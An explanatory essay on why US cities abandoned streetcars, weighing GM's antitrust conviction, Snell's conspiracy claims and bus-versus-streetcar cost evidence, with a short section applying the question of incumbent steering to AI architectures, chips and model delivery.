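# How far incumbent firms steer which technology wins: the American streetcar debate and its lessons for AI

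## What would it mean for a firm to steer a technology?

The American streetcar debate is a long-running argument over why US cities scrapped their electric street railways and how much General Motors (GM), the car maker, had to do with it. Electric streetcars arrived in 1888 and spread fast. By the First World War, few towns of more than 10,000 people lacked a system, according to Slater (1997) in *General Motors and the Demise of Streetcars*. By the 1960s, nearly every transit system had switched entirely to buses. The number of streetcars fell from 27,000 in 1940 to 1,300 in 1970, according to the historian Robert Post in American Heritage's *The Myth Behind the Streetcar's Revival* (2024).

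In 1974 Bradford Snell, a lawyer working for a Senate antitrust subcommittee, testified that GM and its allies in oil and tyres had bought up streetcar systems and replaced them with buses, expecting riders to dislike the buses and buy cars. A jury had convicted GM and its partners in 1949, but the case concerned the sale of buses and supplies. Snell's story later appeared in magazines, on television and in the plot of the 1988 film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*. Slater calls it "utter nonsense". Post, a self-confessed trolley fan, also rejects it, but thinks belief in it helped win public money for the new rail lines that Los Angeles and other cities have built since.

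### The vehicles, and who ran them

A streetcar, which Americans also call a trolley, is a passenger car that runs on rails in the street and takes electric power from an overhead wire. A motor bus needs only a road and carries its own engine, which burned petrol at first and, from the mid-1930s, increasingly diesel. A trolleybus is an electric bus that draws power from overhead wires and runs on rubber tyres instead of rails.

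*Kennedy, 60 Minutes, and Roger Rabbit* (Bianco 1998) describes an industry that badly needed new vehicles, since most American streetcars were at least twenty-five years old by 1935. In the late 1930s, a company could buy motor buses, trolleybuses or PCC cars. Salt Lake City had installed trolleybuses on a large scale in 1928, and a committee of street railway presidents had spent six years developing the PCC car, a light, fast streetcar with more than fifty seats. People in the trade broadly agreed that streetcars suited the busiest routes, trolleybuses lighter ones, and motor buses the lightest. Had companies followed that rule, many large cities would presumably have ended up with a mixture. Any account of the period has to explain why motor buses took over nearly all routes, including ones the trade had thought unsuitable for them.

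Private companies ran most streetcar systems. Electric utilities owned some of them, and others belonged to people who made their profits elsewhere. For example, Henry Huntington built the Pacific Electric, the "Red Cars" of greater Los Angeles, largely to sell homesites along its lines. In 1910 he sold out to the Southern Pacific Railroad, which made its money there by hauling freight. Each company worked under a franchise, a city's permission to use the streets in return for certain duties. It typically had to pave the streets it ran on, charge one flat fare whatever the distance, and keep running lines that lost money. City councils and state utility commissions enforced these duties because they regarded street railways as monopolies, and Bianco argues that they kept doing so long after cars had ended the monopoly. So GM was never the only outsider that influenced what ran on the streets.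 A public transit authority closed the last streetcar lines in Los Angeles in the early 1960s.

### Some terms

An incumbent is a firm that already holds a strong position in a market when a rival technology appears. In the streetcar story, GM was an incumbent in cars, and the street railways were the incumbents in city transit. The railways fought newcomers too.

A technological trajectory is the line of development a technology follows once engineers, firms and users build on one basic design. The motor bus had one from about 1920, when makers began to add better tyres, then diesel engines and automatic transmissions, to the same basic vehicle. Complementary infrastructure is whatever a technology needs around it to work. Streetcars needed rails, wires and a power supply, while buses needed paved streets, which cities were providing anyway for cars. Lock-in occurs when switching to another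 technology costs too much for any one user or firm, even if the other technology would serve all of them better. Urban form is how dense and spread out a city is, and where its homes and jobs are.

A firm steers a technology when its deliberate actions make the technology win or lose, and the opposite would otherwise have happened. By this definition, a firm that backs a technology that would have won anyway, or that profits from a change already under way, has not steered it.

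### Four things a claim of steering must show

A firm steered a technology only if all four of these conditions hold: it intended the outcome, it had the means to bring it about, its action changed the outcome, and the change lasted.

To steer a technology, a firm has to intend the outcome. A dairy might buy the only glassworks in its region for the land and shut it down, pushing every other dairy from bottles into cartons. It would have made cartons win without intending to. The intention also has to match the outcome in dispute, and much of the streetcar debate is about what GM intended. David Jones, a transit analyst whose view Bianco sets out, thinks GM wanted to sell diesel buses to operators who distrusted them, and to do it by foreclosure, which means shutting rival technologies out of a group of customers. He thinks the main loser was the trolleybus. Snell thought GM saw the bus as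 only a stage on the way to the private car. Both interpret the same purchases and contracts, but a document proving that GM wanted to shut out rivals to its buses would not prove that it wanted to replace transit with cars.

A firm's means are easier to check than its intent. If a typewriter maker's directors resolved to kill the word processor but funded only a dozen magazine advertisements, their resolution would not explain what happened to the typewriter. A firm has means if it owns its customers, controls a part that rivals need, or can offer struggling customers money they cannot get elsewhere. Scale also matters. Post estimates that the alleged conspirators reached about sixty of some six hundred American transit systems, mostly in smaller cities. That limits what they could have achieved directly by buying transit companies, though the converted cities might also have influenced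 others by example.

The hardest thing to show is that the firm's action changed the outcome. Suppose a ferry company buys a competing hovercraft service and scraps the craft in the spring, and a bridge opens in the autumn. The company meant to destroy the service and had the power to do it, but the bridge would have closed it a few months later. Judging such a case requires knowing what would have happened if the firm had not acted, which nobody can observe. Historians approximate this by looking at cities where the firm had no stake, or at other countries.

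Once a contest over a technology has ended, the result comes to look necessary and people lose sight of the alternatives, as Norton (2008) describes in *Fighting Traffic*. Norton's example is the word "jaywalker". In 1920 most people who crossed a street wherever they liked would have objected to the term, but after 1930 most of them would have agreed that it fitted. Someone who looks back after such a change may conclude too quickly that the loser never had a chance. Snell's account still needs positive evidence, but so does the claim that the outcome would have happened anyway, because that is also a claim about a counterfactual.

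To count as steering, the change also has to last. A cinema chain might pay every electrical shop in a town not to stock home projectors for two years. If, soon after the contracts lapsed, as many households owned one as in the next town, the chain would only have delayed the technology. The street railways did something similar to the jitney, a private car or small bus that carried passengers along streetcar routes for a small fare. Slater reports that licensed jitneys peaked at an estimated 62,000 in 1915 and fell to about 6,000 by the end of 1916, after streetcar companies persuaded local governments to require costly liability bonds, minimum hours and much else. Yet by 1929 motor buses, which had grown out of the jitney trade, were carrying 2.6 billion riders a year.

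Hastening a technology's decline can have permanent effects, however. If a firm brings forward the closure of a streetcar line by ten years and the city then tears up the rails, a later council that wants streetcars again must pay far more than it would have cost to keep them. Cases where a firm merely hastened an outcome may therefore deserve a second look if the infrastructure the technology relied on was removed in the meantime.

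### Who blames what

Snell's corporate-conspiracy account asserts all four things. Bianco quotes Snell's charge that GM and National City Lines, the holding company through which GM and its partners invested in local transit, destroyed more than a hundred electric rail systems in forty-five cities. The journalist Jonathan Kwitny made the same argument in *Harper's* in 1981. The economist David St. Clair saw that there would have been little need for a conspiracy unless the motor bus was the inferior vehicle, and he concluded that it was.

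Writers who attribute the streetcar's decline to cost and regulation dispute the third claim. They include Slater, Post and the transport economist George Hilton, who testified against Snell's report in 1974. They argue that the bus became the cheaper vehicle as tracks wore out and franchise duties weighed on the street railways. Slater adds that regulation protected the streetcar, and that buses would have won sooner without it. This account is compatible with GM's guilt. Slater grants that GM obviously wanted to replace streetcars with buses and that a court convicted it of conspiring to monopolise supplies. Post also separates GM's conduct from the cause of the streetcar's decline in *The Streetcar Conspiracy* (2025), a reply to an angry reader, which describes the street railway industry as "already adept at self-destruction".

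These writers disagree about how much cost alone explains. Bianco also rejects Snell, but holds public policy at least as responsible as the bus makers, because regulators pressed companies to modernise and expand when they could afford neither. In *General Motors and Mass Transit...Again*, Cudahy (1998) replied to Slater that economics cannot explain the shift to buses without the often illogical workings of public policy.

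A third group argues that people wanted cars and bought them once they could afford to, because a car goes from door to door at the hour its owner chooses. If so, streetcars declined because riders left them, and GM's dealings with transit companies mattered little. This group includes the historian Scott Bottles, writing on Los Angeles, and many urban economists. Hilton partly belongs here too, since Post reports that Hilton attributed the end of the Red Cars to a shift in public preference. In the Common Edge interview *Why Mass Transit in America Disappeared*, the historian Nicholas Dagen Bloom says that America essentially chose the car, for several reasons, including collusion by car companies. Bloom's idea of choice includes political decisions as well as purchases. Governing summarised Bloom's recent book on transit as a story of leaders and voters who declined to invest in transit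 at several moments of crisis.

Norton describes an earlier contest, over what streets were for. Streets had belonged chiefly to pedestrians, horse-drawn vehicles and streetcars. Norton argues that between about 1915 and 1930, car clubs, dealers and manufacturers, who called themselves "motordom", changed this, so that by 1930 most people accepted that streets were mainly for motor traffic. Motordom acted deliberately, but it was a loose coalition that changed custom and law, whereas Snell describes a firm and its partners. Norton's evidence could be entirely right even if Snell's is entirely wrong. It also complicates the passenger-choice account, because a household that chose a car in 1935 chose it for streets that motordom had already remade.

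### Losing the streetcar and spreading the city

Arguments about GM often mix a change of vehicle, the end of the streetcar, with a change of urban form, the spread of American cities into low-density suburbs that depend on the car. For example, a reader who defended the conspiracy account in a letter to American Heritage claimed that the switch to buses sped up the loss of transit riders, worsened traffic, and hastened the move from city to suburb. The reader thought the damage to the landscape might take a century to repair.

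Each step in that chain needs its own evidence. A city can lose its streetcars and keep its public transport, since buses often ran along the same routes. Streetcars also spread cities themselves, and Huntington's Red Cars existed in good part to make distant subdivisions saleable. The spread of cities may in turn have contributed to the streetcar's decline. Bianco notes that most companies began to lose riders around 1920, well over a decade before National City Lines existed, and that the losses came outside the rush hours, as people found shops and entertainment nearer home and used their cars for outings.

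GM might have steered cities from one kind of transit vehicle to another without measurably affecting where Americans live, or it might have affected neither. To establish that GM caused the suburbs, one would have to show that it changed which vehicles cities used, that this change moved riders into cars when they would otherwise have stayed with transit, and that those riders, rather than the far larger number of people who bought cars for other reasons, changed the shape of the city.

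### The same question about AI

In artificial intelligence, too, a firm could steer the technology on at least three levels. The lowest is architecture, the basic design that determines how a model processes information. Nearly all large language models use one called the transformer, and the question is whether a leading developer could keep it dominant when a better design was available. The second level is infrastructure, which includes accelerators (chips that do the arithmetic of AI models quickly), the software written for them and the data centres that house them. Suspicion here would fall on chip makers as much as on developers, much as it fell on a bus maker and its tyre and fuel suppliers. The third is delivery, or how AI reaches the people who use it. A developer can rent out access to a model that stays on its own servers, or publish the model's trained parameters so that others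 can run and change it (an open-weight model). The four claims apply separately at each level. A firm might be fully able to decide how customers get AI but have no power over which architecture wins, and evidence that it had locked in one level would not show that it had locked in the others.

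## What did General Motors and its partners do, and what were they convicted of?

The best evidence of what GM did to the streetcars comes from two antitrust cases, one criminal and one civil, that the US government brought against it and its partners in 1947. Prosecutors had the companies' letters and contracts. In *United States v. National City Lines, Inc., et al* (1951), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the criminal convictions and described the scheme in some detail. The court had to decide only whether a jury could reasonably have convicted, so where the evidence allowed more than one inference, Judge Lindley's opinion gave the one that supported the verdict. The two sides disputed fairly few of the facts.

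### A bus company short of money

National City Lines (NCL) grew out of a business that had two second-hand buses in Minnesota in 1920. It became a holding company in 1936, and by April 1939 it owned or controlled 29 local transit companies in 27 cities. An affiliate, Pacific City Lines, began acquiring transit companies on the West Coast in January 1938, and another, American City Lines, began doing so in the larger cities in 1943. When the government brought its indictment in April 1947, the group controlled 46 transit systems in 45 cities across 16 states.

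By Lindley's account, NCL conceived a plan in 1938 to buy transit systems in cities where streetcars were "no longer practicable" and run buses there instead. Many systems were probably for sale, because the federal Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 obliged electric utilities to sell their transit lines by 1938 (Span 2003, *Paving the Way for Buses*). NCL had little capital, and it believed from earlier dealings with the public markets that it could not raise enough there. So it sought money from companies whose products it already used: GM for buses, Firestone for tyres, and Phillips Petroleum for fuel in the Midwest. Pacific City Lines approached GM, Firestone and Standard Oil of California. Mack, another bus maker, also took part.

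Some later writers, however, say that GM created NCL. They include Span, who thinks little of the Snell report, and Guilbault, who defends the conspiracy account in *Sorry Van*. GM did have a use for such a company. It had controlled the bus maker Yellow Truck and Coach since 1925, and Guilbault reports that Yellow lost $6.8 million in 1927 and lost money in seven of its first ten years under GM. Around 1932 GM set up a subsidiary, United Cities Motor Transport, to buy transit companies and switch them to GM buses, but it found only a few small ones for sale. When it tried Portland, Oregon, in 1933, voters rejected the plan and the transit industry's own association censured the subsidiary, which soon folded.

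Guilbault believes that GM then handed the job to the Fitzgerald brothers, who ran NCL. That could be right, but the evidence in court does not fit it very well. Until NCL signed the supply contracts, it bought its buses and fuel from several firms and had no long-term contract with any of them, which would be odd for a company GM had created to sell GM buses. Lindley thought the jury could infer that NCL had proposed the financing and that the suppliers had proposed the exclusive contracts. If so, NCL brought the plan to GM, and GM and the other suppliers made exclusive contracts a condition of funding it.

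### How the money went round

Phillips's stock purchase shows how the arrangement worked. In an April 1939 letter, NCL reminded Phillips that it was paying $50 a share for preferred stock that traded, thinly, at about $40. Preferred stock pays its dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything and usually carries no vote. In return for the premium of about 25%, Phillips got a ten-year requirements contract, in which a buyer agrees to take all it needs of a product from one supplier. The letter also warned Phillips that some of its privileges under the oil contract depended on its keeping the stock.

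NCL spent the money on more transit companies. Each company it acquired had to end its contracts with competing suppliers as soon as it could. It then bought tyres from Firestone, buses from GM or Mack, and fuel from whichever of the two oil companies served that part of the country. So each acquisition enlarged a market that the suppliers had to themselves, and gave them a reason to fund the next one. The government also charged that NCL could not sell a transit company unless the new owner took over the obligation to buy from the same suppliers.

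The suppliers paid more than $9 million for stock in all. If they all overpaid at the rate Phillips did, about $1.8 million of that was a payment for the group's business. Their sales to the group from 1937 to May 1947 came to more than $37 million, so the premium was roughly five cents per dollar of sales. This is only a rough estimate, because the $50 and $40 figures come from one letter, and Lindley says only that the other purchases were also above the market price. Still, it suggests that the suppliers were buying customers fairly cheaply.

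The term that mattered most for streetcars was the transit companies' agreement not to change their type of equipment, or buy new equipment, if that meant using "any fuel or means of propulsion other than gas". This ruled out new streetcars and trolleybuses. The companies did not have to scrap the streetcars they already had, but most of those were old and could only be run until they wore out.

Taken literally, the wording would also have kept out diesel buses, which GM had been selling since 1936. Lindley was summing up several contracts at once, so "gas" may be loose shorthand for whatever the oil companies sold. It is also unclear how strictly the suppliers enforced their terms. Span reports that around 1946, as the government began to investigate, NCL's Baltimore company bought 165 buses from Brill, a rival of GM, and its Los Angeles company bought 40 new PCC streetcars. Span takes these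 orders as an admission of guilt. They may also mean that the suppliers could waive the rules when it suited them, since according to the indictment NCL could buy elsewhere with their consent.

### Did the suppliers act together?

Each supplier had signed its own contract with NCL, but the defendants' letters made it hard to believe their claim that each had negotiated alone. In February 1938 NCL told Standard that the proposed contract for NCL stock "must be sent" to GM's bus subsidiary as well. In July 1939 a Phillips executive wrote to Firestone that GM and Mack were "going in for $500,000 each" on the same basis as the others. Firestone replied that they would "probably all benefit". Under its contract, Firestone bought stock relying on NCL's promise to raise the rest of a $1.5 million expansion fund.

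An oil company and a tyre company discussed a bus maker's investments, which they had no obvious reason to do unless all of them saw the contracts as parts of one deal. Some of the defendants had called it a "larger deal" in writing. The Seventh Circuit held that this was clearly enough evidence for the jury. GM and Mack were also competitors, yet they had agreed to share a customer that would buy from no other bus maker.

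### Two counts, two verdicts

The government charged nine companies and seven of their officers and directors under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. One count alleged that they had conspired to gain control of a substantial number of transit companies and to shut competitors out of selling buses, fuel and tyres to them. The other alleged only that they had conspired to monopolise the sale of those supplies to transit companies that NCL and its affiliates controlled or would come to control.

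In 1949 the jury acquitted the defendants of conspiring to control transit companies but convicted them of conspiring to monopolise the supplies. American City Lines was no longer a defendant, having merged with NCL in 1946. Neither charge concerned destroying streetcars or replacing them with buses, and people on both sides of the later argument have got this wrong. Snell told the Senate that a jury had convicted GM of conspiring to replace electric transport with buses. Span, arguing against Snell, says that the government acquitted GM of a conspiracy to destroy streetcars.

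The defendants argued on appeal that the verdicts contradicted each other, because the government had relied on the same evidence for both counts. Lindley disagreed. He held that conspiring to take over transit companies was different from conspiring to corner sales to them, and that the jury could sensibly have decided that the evidence proved only the second. NCL wanted transit companies because it was in the business of running them, while the suppliers wanted buyers, and a supplier can secure a customer's exclusive business without conspiring to control the company. Lindley added that the conviction would stand even if the verdicts were inconsistent, because American courts do not require a guilty verdict on one count to be consistent with an acquittal on another.

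The defendants had a better argument about what counts as a monopoly. They said any firm that signs an exclusive contract "monopolises" that one customer, and Congress cannot have meant to make that a crime. But the Sherman Act forbids conspiring to monopolise "any part" of trade between the states, and the Supreme Court had recently applied those words to the purchase of some 5,000 replacement taxis in four cities. Lindley applied that ruling to the bus case, which involved forty-five cities, by copying out a paragraph of it with "bus" in place of "cab".

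This legal standard limits what we can learn from the case about the streetcar. Because a "substantial segment" of trade was enough, the government never had to show how much of the national market NCL represented, and the trial judge did not let the defendants prove that it was a small part. The judge also excluded an expert who would have testified that American suppliers had long routinely financed their customers. The appeals court upheld that decision, reasoning that a common practice can still be illegal. The defendants explained their motives to the jury, but the government had to prove only that they intended to shut out competitors, not that any city would otherwise have kept its streetcars.

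### Small fines and a long civil case

Each company paid a fine of $5,000, and each executive paid one dollar. The eight companies' fines came to $40,000, against sales to the NCL group of more than $11 million in 1946 alone. According to Guilbault, the prosecutor, William Dixon, was "shocked and disgusted". The trial judge may have had doubts about the verdict. A copy of Wikipedia's article on the case, at Knowledge (XXG), quotes him as telling counsel that, without a jury, "I might not have come to the same conclusion". A Wikipedia copy is weak authority for what a judge said in court, but the remark would fit the size of the fines. Lindley also called the sufficiency of the evidence a difficult question.

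The civil suit, in which the government sought orders to stop the practices, went on for another four years after the appeal. NCL and Pacific City Lines settled in December 1954 without admitting anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Final Judgment* barred NCL from buying supplies on condition that the supplier bought its stock, and from accepting financing tied to a supply deal. NCL also could not let a supplier restrict where it operated or what equipment, "of any type whatsoever", it bought or converted to. It had to advertise for bids in the trade press and take the lowest responsible one, with fuel contracts limited to one year and tyre contracts to three.

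The judgment lists 37 local companies to which this applied. Apart from Los Angeles and St. Louis, they mostly served smaller cities such as Kalamazoo, Terre Haute and Stockton.

The suppliers did not settle, and Judge Julius Hoffman heard their case without a jury in January 1955. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Final Judgment and Decree* (1955) cancelled three of Standard Oil of California's fuel contracts, all of which would have expired the following April. Hoffman found for the defendants on everything else and dismissed the action. GM, whose lawyers are listed in the court's opinion, *United States v. National City Lines* (1955), therefore had a criminal conviction but no civil order against it. These results are compatible because a court considering an injunction mainly decides what it needs to prevent in future.

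Guilbault reports that in 1965, after years of further antitrust litigation over its dominance in buses, GM signed a settlement that required it to license its technology. The NCL judgments were still in force in 2019, when the U.S. Department of Justice invited public comment on whether to end them (*U.S. v. National City Lines, Inc., et al*, 2019).

### A ruling that both sides can quote

Lindley's statement that NCL went after cities where streetcars were "no longer practicable" is weaker evidence than it looks that those cities would soon have switched to buses without GM. It describes NCL's intentions in 1938, and nobody at the trial needed to establish whether streetcars in any particular city had in fact become impracticable. That seems doubtful in two places Guilbault cites, Butte, Montana, and Beaumont, Texas, where the owners had invested substantially in their streetcar lines less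 than five years before NCL arrived. The spending does not prove that the lines were profitable, but it suggests that the owners expected to keep running them.

Those who blame GM can point to the propulsion clause and argue that nobody would have bothered to forbid new streetcars if they had no future in these cities. But the suppliers' lawyers may simply have asked for as much as they could get, or the rival they had in mind may have been the trolleybus, as David Jones's interpretation would predict.

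Either way, the clause is good evidence that the suppliers meant to keep rival vehicles out of the cities NCL controlled and had the means to do so. It is much weaker evidence that they changed which vehicles those cities ended up with. Promising not to buy streetcars was a real concession for a transit company considering a mixed fleet, but not for one that had already decided to switch to buses. The ruling doesn't show which companies were which. Finding out would take city-by-city records of what each company planned before NCL bought it.

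### What Snell added in 1974

The case drew little attention for the next two decades. On 26 February 1974, Bradford Snell presented a 103-page report, *American Ground Transport*, to the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. Snell had been a scholar at the Brookings Institution and a lawyer at a large San Francisco firm, and a public policy foundation, the Stern Fund, had paid for the research. The subcommittee was considering a bill to break up concentrated industries, and Snell proposed in his subtitle "restructuring" the makers of cars, trucks, buses and trains. The streetcars were only one part of his argument for breaking up GM. He also blamed GM for the replacement of electric locomotives by diesels and accused the company of collaborating with the Nazis.

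Snell's claims about the streetcars went beyond the verdict in three main ways. He claimed that the purpose of the scheme was to destroy electric transit, whereas the government had charged a conspiracy to sell supplies. He claimed that it harmed the travelling public as well as the suppliers' competitors, because the streetcars had been "vastly superior" in speed and comfort to the buses that replaced them. He also claimed that the buses were so noisy and smelly that they had "sold millions of private automobiles".

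The mayors of San Francisco and Los Angeles both supported Snell at the hearings. Joseph Alioto of San Francisco, an experienced antitrust lawyer, praised the report. Tom Bradley of Los Angeles sent written testimony, but Slater found that much of its streetcar material repeated Snell word for word, so it adds little independent support.

GM answered in April with a 67-page rebuttal, *The truth about "American ground transport"* (1974). The Senate Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly printed it alongside Snell's report in an appendix to its hearings, *Industrial reorganization act*. GM argued that New York had wanted buses long before the company was involved. It quoted a spokesman for a leading civic organisation, who had said in 1930 that nearly every civic group in Manhattan had for years wanted buses to replace streetcars in midtown and downtown. GM would have chosen its quotations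 carefully, but this one predates the conversion.

The most damaging witness against Snell was George Hilton of UCLA, who had no stake in the matter. Hilton had chaired a presidential task force on transport policy and co-written the standard book on America's interurbans, the electric railways that ran between towns. Slater calls that book the most important scholarly work Snell cited. In the April 1974 hearings of the Senate Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly, *The Industrial Reorganization Act* (1974), Hilton testified that parts of Snell's report were "so completely oversimplified that it is difficult to take seriously". At the end of a long appearance, he told the senators, "I haven't exhausted the misrepresentations". He did correct the report on Los Angeles, where the Pacific Electric's Red Cars had never belonged to NCL.

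### Checking Snell against the record

Many of Snell's and Hilton's words here come from Slater, a businessman who sat on an advisory board of the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, and is hardly neutral. But several of Snell's statements can be compared directly with the court papers or with the history of particular companies.

Snell's description of the verdict is wrong, as the two counts show. The statement that the government had criminally charged GM over the destruction of 100 electric rail systems is also wrong. The indictment covered the supply of 46 transit systems, and Lindley does not say how many of them still ran streetcars when NCL bought them. According to Span, NCL and its affiliates acquired 62 companies over the years, ended streetcar service at 23 of them, and cut it back in five larger cities. Snell may have reached 100 by adding conversions by other companies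 linked to GM, but those conversions were not part of the case.

Snell claimed that GM and an affiliate, the Omnibus Corporation, had converted New York's streetcar system to buses within eighteen months, and that this was the turning point for the industry. Of the 43 routes Slater examined, Omnibus took over and converted ten in 1936. Sixteen had always had buses or jitneys, ten had lost their streetcars with little involvement from Omnibus, and seven kept theirs until 1948. Span adds that one of the main operators had offered to tear up 46 miles of track as early as 1924 to escape its paving costs and a fare stuck at five cents.

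GM's part in New York was real but much smaller than Snell claimed. Span accepts that John Ritchie was both chairman of GM's bus division and president of Omnibus. Counting routes also leaves out their length, and Guilbault puts the track that Omnibus removed at 92 miles.

The report's railway example is weak too, though its critics have slightly overstated the point. Snell wrote that the New Haven Railroad made an operating profit throughout its fifty years of electric running, until GM's diesels replaced its electric locomotives. Span objects that the railroad was bankrupt from 1937 to 1947. But a railroad can cover its running costs and still go bankrupt on its debts, so the bankruptcy alone does not refute Snell. Span is more convincing in pointing out that the first diesels replaced steam engines and that the main line from New Haven to New York stayed electric.

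The court papers neither support nor contradict the best-remembered part of Snell's story, that GM ruined transit to sell cars. Car sales played no part in the convictions. If anything, the contracts are evidence against it, because a ten-year right to supply all of a company's buses, tyres and fuel is worth more when the buses are full and the company is growing. Firestone and Phillips would have been foolish to pay a premium for customers they expected to put out of business.

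GM might still have reasoned differently, since it sold far more cars than buses and could have gained whether a transit company failed or succeeded. No letter in Lindley's opinion suggests that GM reasoned this way. Snell's claim could be right about the effect even if nobody planned it, but only if the buses were worse than what they replaced, which depends partly on what each vehicle cost to run.

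## Was the bus cheaper than the streetcar?

If motor buses were cheaper than streetcars, transit companies had a good reason to buy them whatever GM did; otherwise, we need another explanation for why so many companies bought them. In *The Motorization and Decline of Urban Public Transit, 1935–1950*, St. Clair (1981) pointed out that Snell and GM had argued about this before the Senate without giving economic data. St. Clair compared the costs and profits of motor buses, streetcars and trolleybuses, and concluded that the motor bus was inferior to both alternatives. Slater (1997) concluded that companies switched to buses because buses cost less.

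Both could be partly right, because they compared different things.

### Slater's figures

In Slater's account, the bus gradually became cheaper than the streetcar, starting on the routes with the fewest passengers. Before 1915 streetcars were much cheaper to run. Honolulu tried buses in 1914 and gave them up as too expensive, then tried again in 1923 and kept them. In 1920 a bus generally still cost more to run than a streetcar, but on quiet routes it was already cheaper once the cost of rails and wires was included. By 1950, Slater thinks, the bus was cheaper on even the busiest routes.

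Quiet routes switched to buses first because rails and wires cost about the same however many people ride. Slater compares a line that runs a one-third-full car every fifteen minutes with a city line that runs a full car every three minutes. The quiet line has a fifth as many cars and a third as many people in each, so its depreciation and interest per passenger are fifteen times as high.

For the years in dispute, Slater relies on a few press reports. In 1936 *Fortune* magazine put the running cost of a large bus at about four-fifths of a streetcar's. In 1938 the street railway in New Bedford, Massachusetts, reported that its buses cost nearly 20% less per seat-mile (one seat carried one mile). San Francisco reported in 1949 that buses cost $4.50 an hour and streetcars $7.11. In 1961 Philadelphia reported costs of 47.7 cents a mile for buses and 93.5 cents for its rail lines.

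Slater attributes much of the saving to speed. The driver's wage was the biggest cost, and a vehicle that goes 50% faster covers its route in two-thirds of the time, which cuts the driver's cost per passenger by a third. New Bedford found its new buses 60% faster than its streetcars, and Jacksonville, Florida, reported that its buses were 40% faster. But a new bus would have been faster than a twenty-five-year-old streetcar in any case, and the PCC car, a newer streetcar, was also designed to be fast.

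Slater took up the subject when Honolulu began considering a rail line, and he wrote a regular newspaper column there on public policy. This background doesn't make his numbers wrong, but he chose them, and most have problems. The *Fortune* figure covers only running costs. It is from a profile of Yellow Truck & Coach, GM's bus subsidiary, and may well have come from the company.

The Philadelphia figures come from a company that NCL had taken over in the mid-1950s. According to Market Street Railway's *Historic Streetcars in San Francisco*, the city lost almost 1,000 streetcars between 1954 and 1958, as the company converted or closed three-quarters of its lines. By 1961 the few remaining lines probably had to cover the cost of substations and workshops built for many more. Cost per mile also doesn't account for the number of passengers. A big streetcar moving slowly through downtown costs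 more per mile than a bus on an open suburban road, even if it costs less per passenger.

Slater gives no figure for the cost of new streetcars, only opinion. He quotes Brian Cudahy, who wrote in his history of mass transit that in the late 1940s there was "wide agreement" that a new diesel bus was considerably cheaper to run and maintain than a streetcar, "old or new".

### Two crew or one?

San Francisco looks like a better test because the city owned its railway, but a streetcar there had a crew of two and a bus had only a driver. This difference was partly a matter of law. An ordinance that Judge Haney quoted in a 1938 federal appeal required every streetcar carrying passengers to have a motorman and a conductor.

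If the driver accounted for half of the bus's $4.50 an hour in Slater's comparison, and a conductor cost the same as a driver, the conductor added $2.25 an hour to the cost of the streetcar. Without the conductor, the streetcar would have cost $4.86 an hour, only 8% more than the bus. If the driver accounted for a third, the one-person streetcar would have cost $5.61, or 25% more. On either assumption, the conductor explains more than half of the gap. San Francisco's two-person crews were also unusual. In 1949 a consulting engineer, Arthur Jenkins, told the city's supervisors that almost every other American city with streetcars ran them with one person.

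Market Street Railway's *Rails to rubber*, a history by a nonprofit that restores old streetcars, blames the two-person rule for the failure of a post-war plan to buy 313 PCC cars for San Francisco's main lines. The PCC's designers had meant it to need only one operator, which would have halved the labour cost. Detroit's unions had already agreed to this, but San Francisco's had not. Buying buses did save the city money, but much of the saving came from avoiding the two-person rule.

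San Francisco also preferred electric trolleybuses to motor buses on many of its main routes. In 1947 the mayor proposed replacing all but seven streetcar lines, mostly with trolleybuses, according to Market Street Railway's *1947*. New motor buses took over most of the Market Street lines in 1948, and trolleybuses replaced them on most of those lines about a year later, once crews had strung the wires. The city had special reasons to like trolleybuses, since it owned its power supply, it could reuse the streetcars' poles and feeder cables, and the electricians' union campaigned for them. Still, the city that supplied Slater's 1949 figures is odd evidence for the superiority of the motor bus.

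### The trouble with averages

St. Clair avoided the problem of hand-picked cities by using aggregate data from trade sources to compare the costs and profits of motor buses, trolleybuses and streetcars across the industry from 1935 to 1950. In this comparison the motor bus did worst, which supports the premise Snell's argument needed.

An industry average, however, reflects the routes as well as the vehicle. Bianco explains that companies put motor buses mainly on the routes with the fewest passengers, including suburban ones they served only because regulators made them. Buses lost money there, but streetcars would have lost more, since they would have needed new track for a few passengers an hour. So the average bus could look less profitable than the average streetcar even if the bus was the better choice on every route it served. Commercial Motor, a British trade paper, warned in 1934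 that nobody could sensibly compare the published costs of buses, trolleybuses and trams as they stood.

*The Trolley Coach In the Modern Transit System* (Guernsey, 1947) uses cost curves to compare motor buses, trolleybuses and streetcars at the same levels of traffic. Per seat-mile, motor buses were cheapest on routes carrying fewer than 800 passengers an hour, trolleybuses between 800 and 3,500, and streetcars above that. With full forty-seat vehicles, 800 passengers an hour requires one every three minutes, and 3,500 requires one about every forty seconds. These results match the trade's own rule of thumb, but they contradict Slater's claim that the bus had won everywhere by 1950, unless a great deal changed in three years.

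St. Clair's study includes the Second World War, which complicates the comparison in two more ways. The government rationed petrol, tyres and cars, so riders crowded back onto transit. Full vehicles spread the cost of rails and wires over more people, which would have helped the electric vehicles most. Some of the wartime profit also came from putting off maintenance while heavy traffic wore out the track, which left the cost of repairs to later years.

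The motor bus also changed. Roger Kyes, a GM vice-president, testified in 1955 that only seven operators had been willing to use the company's diesel engine in its first year. By 1940, according to David Jones, whom Bianco quotes, 75 companies were running 680 diesel buses. An average for 1935 to 1950 therefore mixes early petrol buses with the much better diesels that companies were buying by the end of the period.

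St. Clair concedes in a note that any programme that replaced "antiquated streetcars" should have lowered costs. So he and Slater agree about the choice many companies faced, between old streetcars and new buses, but disagree about whether a new bus was better than a new streetcar or trolleybus.

### One mile of street

An example with invented numbers shows how much the cheapest choice depends on traffic and the state of the track. Suppose a company must serve one mile of street. A motor bus costs 3 cents for each passenger carried over that mile, including the driver, fuel, upkeep and the vehicle itself. The company pays nothing more, because the city maintains the road. A trolleybus costs 2.4 cents per passenger, plus $2,000 a year for the wires. A modern streetcar with one operator costs 2 cents per passenger, plus $3,000 a year to maintain its track and wires. If the track is worn out,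 replacing it adds $6,000 a year in interest and depreciation.

| Yearly cost of one mile | 200,000 passengers | 600,000 passengers | 2,000,000 passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor bus | $6,000 | $18,000 | $60,000 |
| Trolleybus | $6,800 | $16,400 | $50,000 |
| Streetcar, sound track | $7,000 | $15,000 | $43,000 |
| Streetcar, track needs replacing | $13,000 | $21,000 | $49,000 |

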